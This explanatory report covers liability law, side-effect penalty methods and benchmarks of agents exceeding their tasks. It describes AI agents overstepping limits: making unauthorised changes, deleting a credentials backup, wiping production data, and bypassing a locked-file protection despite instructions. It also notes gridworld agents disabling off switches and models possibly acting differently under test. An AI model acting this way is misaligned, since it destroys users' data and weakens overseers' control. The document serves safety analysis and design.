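The EU's new Product Liability Directive is one of the few EU rules under which it matters whether a deletion is reversible. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly lets people claim compensation for destroyed or corrupted data, including the cost of restoring it. If they can retrieve the data at no cost, for example from a backup, there may be no loss to compensate.

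The directive would still not help much here. Only individuals can claim, so it excludes an employer that is a company. It also excludes data that people use for professional purposes, which probably rules out interview notes in a personnel department's files. If the same software had erased someone's family photographs, that person would have a much stronger claim.

The GDPR covers both cases most directly. Its definition of a personal data breach includes accidental destruction and loss, and data protection authorities give accidental deletion as an example. The security duty in Article 32 includes being able to restore access to personal data promptly after an incident. An employer with no backup of 20,000 applicants' files would struggle to show that it had complied. Article 33 requires the employer to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach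 is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This deadline is much shorter than the AI Act's 15 days, and the duty to notify applies even if the harm is not on a large scale.

Even under the GDPR, neither notification nor a fine would restore the applicant's notes. A court might draw conclusions against the employer from the missing evidence, depending on national law and the judge. The GDPR does not cover the laboratory's soil measurements, because they are not personal data.

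## What a testable limit on side effects would require

A general limit on irreversible harm would have to protect the laboratory's soil measurements as well as the applicants' files. AI safety researchers have worked on this problem for about a decade. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward depends only on the box.

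The designer can subtract points for breaking a vase, but would then have to do the same for every wall, socket and chair. An objective that covers only one part of the environment in effect gives no weight to the rest, so a tiny gain on the task can outweigh extensive damage elsewhere. If a vendor scores its recruitment assistant only on how quickly it clears expired records, deleting other records does not lower the score.

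Amodei and colleagues discuss one remedy, a penalty for changing the environment, which requires a definition of "change". A spinning fan, for example, could count as unchanging or as always changing, depending on how the designer describes the environment.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define change by what is still possible afterwards. In the simplest version, the reachability R(x; y) is 1 if the system can get from state x to state y in any number of steps, and 0 if it cannot. Let s be the state after an action, b the baseline state for comparison, and |S| the number of possible states. The score is

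(1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0), added up over every state y

This is the average loss of reachability. The "max" means that states which have become easier to reach do not offset the losses.

Suppose an applicant's record can be live, archived or deleted. The baseline is inaction, which leaves it live.

| State to reach | From live (baseline) | From archived | From deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
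| Live | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Archived | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deleted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | – | 0 | 2/3 |

The employer can restore an archived record, so archiving scores 0. Deletion makes two of the three states unreachable, so it scores 2/3. A discounted version also counts how long it takes to reach a state. If each step multiplies reachability by 0.9, archiving scores 0.03 and deletion scores 0.63.

A cruder measure checks only whether the system can return to the baseline. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to avoid breaking the others. Relative reachability distinguishes the two cases, but the difference can be small. If each file has the same three states, deleting k files scores 1 − (1/3)^k, which is 0.67 for one file, 0.89 for two and almost exactly 1 for ten. Deleting the whole archive of 20,000 files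 scores only 1.5 times as much as deleting one. A vendor could avoid this by scoring each file separately and adding the results, which gives about 13,333 for the archive.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how an action changes the system's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of these goals. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the system could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

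penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The system then receives its task reward minus λ × penalty / scale. The scale is typically the total the system could attain across the goals after doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious it should be.

For example, the goals could be finding an applicant's file, producing evidence for a court and changing the payroll, with invented values of 10, 10 and 0 for how well the assistant could attain each after doing nothing. If it deletes the file, the first two values fall to 0 and the penalty is 20. If it gives itself access to the payroll system, the third value rises to 10 and the penalty is 10. Relative reachability would not penalise the new access, because no state has become harder to reach.

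Turner and colleagues penalise gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. Disabling the switch lets the agent keep abilities that it would otherwise have lost.

The other goals do not need to resemble what the designer cares about. In the experiments, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues attribute this to overlap between goals, since breaking a machine interferes with every goal that depends on it.

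### Early experiments and remaining difficulties

Both groups tested their measures in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way. Without a penalty, it took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner, where the box got stuck. With a penalty based on either measure, it took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved back.

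Turner and colleagues compared several agents in five gridworlds. The full version of their method achieved the best outcome in all five, while an agent without a penalty failed in three. Relative reachability failed in two. The agent disabled its off switch in one, and in the other it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back on the belt. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass too if it used their baseline and also penalised gains. A later version of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues adopts a variant of that baseline.

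The choice of baseline matters because each option can encourage strange behaviour:

- The starting state: in one gridworld, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, because eating it would be irreversible. A recruitment assistant might stop applicants from withdrawing their applications.
- What would have happened if the system had never acted: suppose the employer tells the assistant to save interview notes that are due for deletion tonight. The assistant saves them, collects its reward and then deletes them, because that returns the world to the baseline.
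- What would have happened without the latest action: this avoids both problems but can miss delayed effects. If the assistant schedules a mass deletion for Friday, every file is still there today, so the designer has to simulate what happens next.

Inaction can be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes and the coffee in it spills anyway, so a penalty measured against inaction does not discourage the agent from spilling the coffee while driving.

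The score also depends on how the designer divides the world into states. If the employer has ten archive folders and each counts as a separate state, deletion makes 11 of 12 states unreachable instead of two of three, although the applicant has lost the same file. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, with the weights possibly learned from human feedback.

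Some tasks require irreversible effects, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, so Krakovna and colleagues weigh the penalty against the task reward. If deleting an expired record earns 1 point and the penalty for any deletion is 2/3, the assistant gains 1/3 for each expired record it deletes and loses 2/3 for each other record. But if it misreads a date and classifies a current record as expired, it will predict a gain of 1/3 and delete the record. A penalty low enough to allow required deletions also allows deletions that the assistant wrongly classifies as required.

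Exact relative reachability is also hard to compute because it compares every pair of states, and an archive of 20,000 files with three states each has about 10^9,542 possible states. For an action such as emailing an applicant, nobody can even list the possible outcomes, because they include everything the applicant might do next. Attainable utility preservation needs estimates only for the chosen goals, so it should scale better. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends it to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the level of caution during use, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. These guarantees do not cover damage that the scoring function misses, because such damage does not count as a violation.

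### Whether current agents stay within their task

Recent tests of language-model agents mostly avoid these difficulties by checking whether the user authorised an action. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes that the request permitted, and a program rather than another AI model compared this list with the changes the agent made.

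Models made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs across 11 models. Rates by model ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. In a typical error, the model replied to a customer as requested but also commented on a linked internal ticket. The rate was about 21% when related items were in different tools, as they are for an assistant connected to both a mailbox and a database, and 9.4% when the item stood alone.

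Ambiguous requests caused the most problems. The agent was instructed to ask the user when a request was ambiguous, for example when it was told to forward an email and two emails matched the description. In 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests, it made a change without asking. Among all runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also included an unauthorised change, though this overstates the problem somewhat because the benchmark automatically counts the goal of an ambiguous task as achieved. For clear requests alone, the figure was 4.1%.

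Coding agents show similar behaviour. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) asked four agents to clean up a folder of five files, two of which were rubbish. Three of the four also deleted a backup of login credentials. *SNARE* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks, based on 10,000 runs. Its method searches for scenarios that bring out this behaviour, so the rate in everyday use may be lower.

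The wording of a test can affect its result. *Overeager Coding Agents* found that if the prompt lists the files the agent may touch, the test measures whether the agent can follow that list. Real users rarely provide such a list, so the agent has to work out the limits from context.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) made their tests more realistic by starting from real coding sessions. They cut each session partway through and had another AI model play the user from that point. In 900 audits of three models, average overeagerness scores ranged from 1.38 to 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten audits received the lowest score. These averages are reassuring about ordinary use, but they are weak evidence about rare, severe errors. An agent that scored 1 in 95 audits and 10 in the other five would average 1.45.

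None of these results measures how often agents cause irreversible harm. SABench counts an unnecessary comment on a ticket as a violation and does not assess severity, whereas the credentials backup may have been the only copy. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes destructive side effects from irreversible actions that an agent takes without confirmation, and a single test could measure both. After each run, the tester would try to undo every unauthorised change and count those that could not be undone.

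### An accident that took nine seconds

In one accident, an AI agent deleted production data, the live data that a business depends on, in nine seconds. A recruiter who needs two minutes to notice a mass deletion could not have stopped it. The blogger mhsu2112, in *9 seconds*, quotes the investigators' main findings, which concern the surrounding systems more than the AI model:

- The agent had access to a long-lived token, a kind of password for software, with far more authority than its task required.
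- The interface it used deleted data immediately, although the dashboard and command-line tools for the same service had stricter safeguards.
- The backup that customers could see was not independent of the data it was meant to protect.

According to the investigators, a person or an ordinary program with the same token could have caused the same loss. The agent caused it faster, through an action unconnected to any task the operator had authorised. A better model might not have issued the command, but a narrower token, a delay before deletion or an independent backup would each have prevented or limited the loss whatever the model did.

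### Reachability as a safety property

A limit could also name a failure state, such as an empty archive, that the system must never enter. It would then rely on the reachability property that AESIA describes and ISO/IEC 24029-2 also defines, which concerns whether the system can enter that state. This property differs from relative reachability, which measures how many options an action closes off.

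To check that a system cannot enter a failure state, an analyst starts with the system's initial state, adds every state it could reach in one step, and repeats this until the failure state appears or there are no new states to add. If the search ends without finding the failure state, the analyst has proved that the system cannot enter it, provided the description of the system is correct.

This is impractical for a whole language model, but the analyst can instead assume that the assistant may send any command at any time and examine only the short program between the assistant and the database. Suppose this program blocks deletions after the first 100 in any hour. The analysis would show that the assistant cannot delete the archive's 20,000 files in one hour but can delete them all in 200 hours. An hourly limit therefore needs a second safeguard, such as keeping deleted files recoverable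 for more than 200 hours.

### An illustrative requirement

The following requirement for the recruitment assistant is an illustration and does not come from any law or standard. A change is "unrequested" if neither the task nor the employer's instructions call for it, and "permanent" if the employer cannot restore the original content within one working day.

| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
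| Recoverable deletion | When the assistant deletes or overwrites a file, a separate program keeps the original for 30 days in a store that the assistant cannot access. |
| Trial run | Before changing more than 20 files in a day, the assistant submits a list of the changes. The program checks it against a separate register of retention dates and lawsuits. |
| Confirmation | An employee approves any permanent act that does not match the register, and any email to more than 50 people. |
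| Metric | The share of tasks with at least one permanent, unrequested change |
| Acceptance criterion | Below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. The assistant must also complete at least 95% of its tasks and ask for confirmation in no more than 2%. |
| Evidence | The permitted changes, listed before the test; copies of the data before and after; the database's own logs; every attempt to restore a file; and the results of all runs |

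The separate program has to enforce these rules because a model may not follow an instruction to ask first. Labels on tools are not enough either. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, lets developers mark a tool as "destructive", but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that these labels are only advisory. The paper also cites POLAR, a guard that blocks actions that are hard to reverse, so the basic technique exists.

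Testing the criterion directly would take nearly 30,000 tasks without a failure. The vendor can reduce that number by testing the assistant and the recovery system separately. If 368 tasks produce no unrequested change, and the employer can restore the data in all of 368 deliberately damaged cases, each failure rate is below 1% with 97.5% confidence. Together, these 736 tests support a rate of permanent loss below 1 in 10,000 with at least 95% confidence.

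Most of the models in SABench would probably fail the first part. If the vendor can show only that fewer than 20% of tasks include an unrequested change, recovery must fail less than once in 2,000 cases. Showing this takes about 7,400 tests without a failure. That is still much less work than running 30,000 full tasks, because a script can damage and restore thousands of files overnight. The simulated damage has to resemble what the assistant might do, including blanking a file without deleting it.

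With these rules, the employer could recover the whole archive after a misread date, and the laboratory its soil measurements. The interview notes are harder to protect. If the employer has recorded the applicant's lawsuit in the register, the program will stop the deletion. If the lawsuit isn't recorded and nobody looks for the notes until day 40, they will be permanently lost.

The recovery period could also conflict with data protection law. The program can move records to the store 30 days before their retention period ends, so that the final deletion happens on time. When an applicant asks for erasure, the employer may need a shorter recovery period.

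### Cost, false alarms and gaming

Storage is a small part of the cost. If each of the 20,000 files is 2 megabytes, a full copy needs 40 gigabytes, which would cost €0.80 a month at €0.02 per gigabyte. Building and maintaining the separate register would cost much more, as would staff time. The objection is stronger for other systems, such as robots. A robot cannot restore a broken vase from a stored copy, so its developer would need a simulator for trial runs and physical limits on what the robot can do.

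False alarms could make the confirmation step useless. Suppose the assistant deletes 300 files a day and one deletion in 1,000 is wrong. A recruiter who had to approve every deletion would see about 1,000 requests for each error and would soon approve them without reading them. If only deletions that don't match the register need approval, and these make up 2% of the total, the recruiter sees six requests a day. Wrong deletions that match the register will still go ahead, so the files must also be recoverable.

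Companies could also game the requirement. An assistant that did nothing would have no side effects, so the criterion includes a minimum rate of completed tasks. A vendor could define the permitted changes so broadly that almost nothing counts as unrequested. An inspector can check for this only if the vendor has to write the list of permitted changes before the test and disclose it. The limit of 20 files applies to all changes in a day, because an assistant could avoid a per-command limit by deleting 19 files at a time.

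A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In the audits by Lim and Neo, no model stated outright that it was being tested, and only five of the 900 audits contained a remark that it might be. This is encouraging, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. Tests of the recovery system avoid this problem because testers cause the damage deliberately, so the results do not depend on the model behaving well.

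Written prohibitions are weaker than technical limits. Lim and Neo also tested whether models would bypass the protection on a locked file. When explicitly told not to, two of the three models stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 still bypassed it in some cases.

### Reversibility in bank supervision

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, already treats reversibility as a factor in assessing AI. On 4 November 2026, it issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the nine factors a bank may consider when classifying the risk of a use include reversibility, autonomy and financial impact. Reversibility may also influence how closely people supervise the system. For example, a bank could let an agent draft letters freely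 but require approval before it sends a payment that the bank cannot recall.

The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting AI agents into risk tiers. It generally bases risk on the possible consequences, the agent's authority and how closely people oversee it, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start transactions may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

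The OCC framework suggests that, for more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may document and test how it would contain and recover from a failure. A bank could use a restoration test like the one in the illustrative requirement, but the framework does not require it. Morrison Foerster notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards, so an examiner can ask whether a bank can reverse an agent's mistakes but cannot fail the bank under the framework for missing a particular recovery rate.
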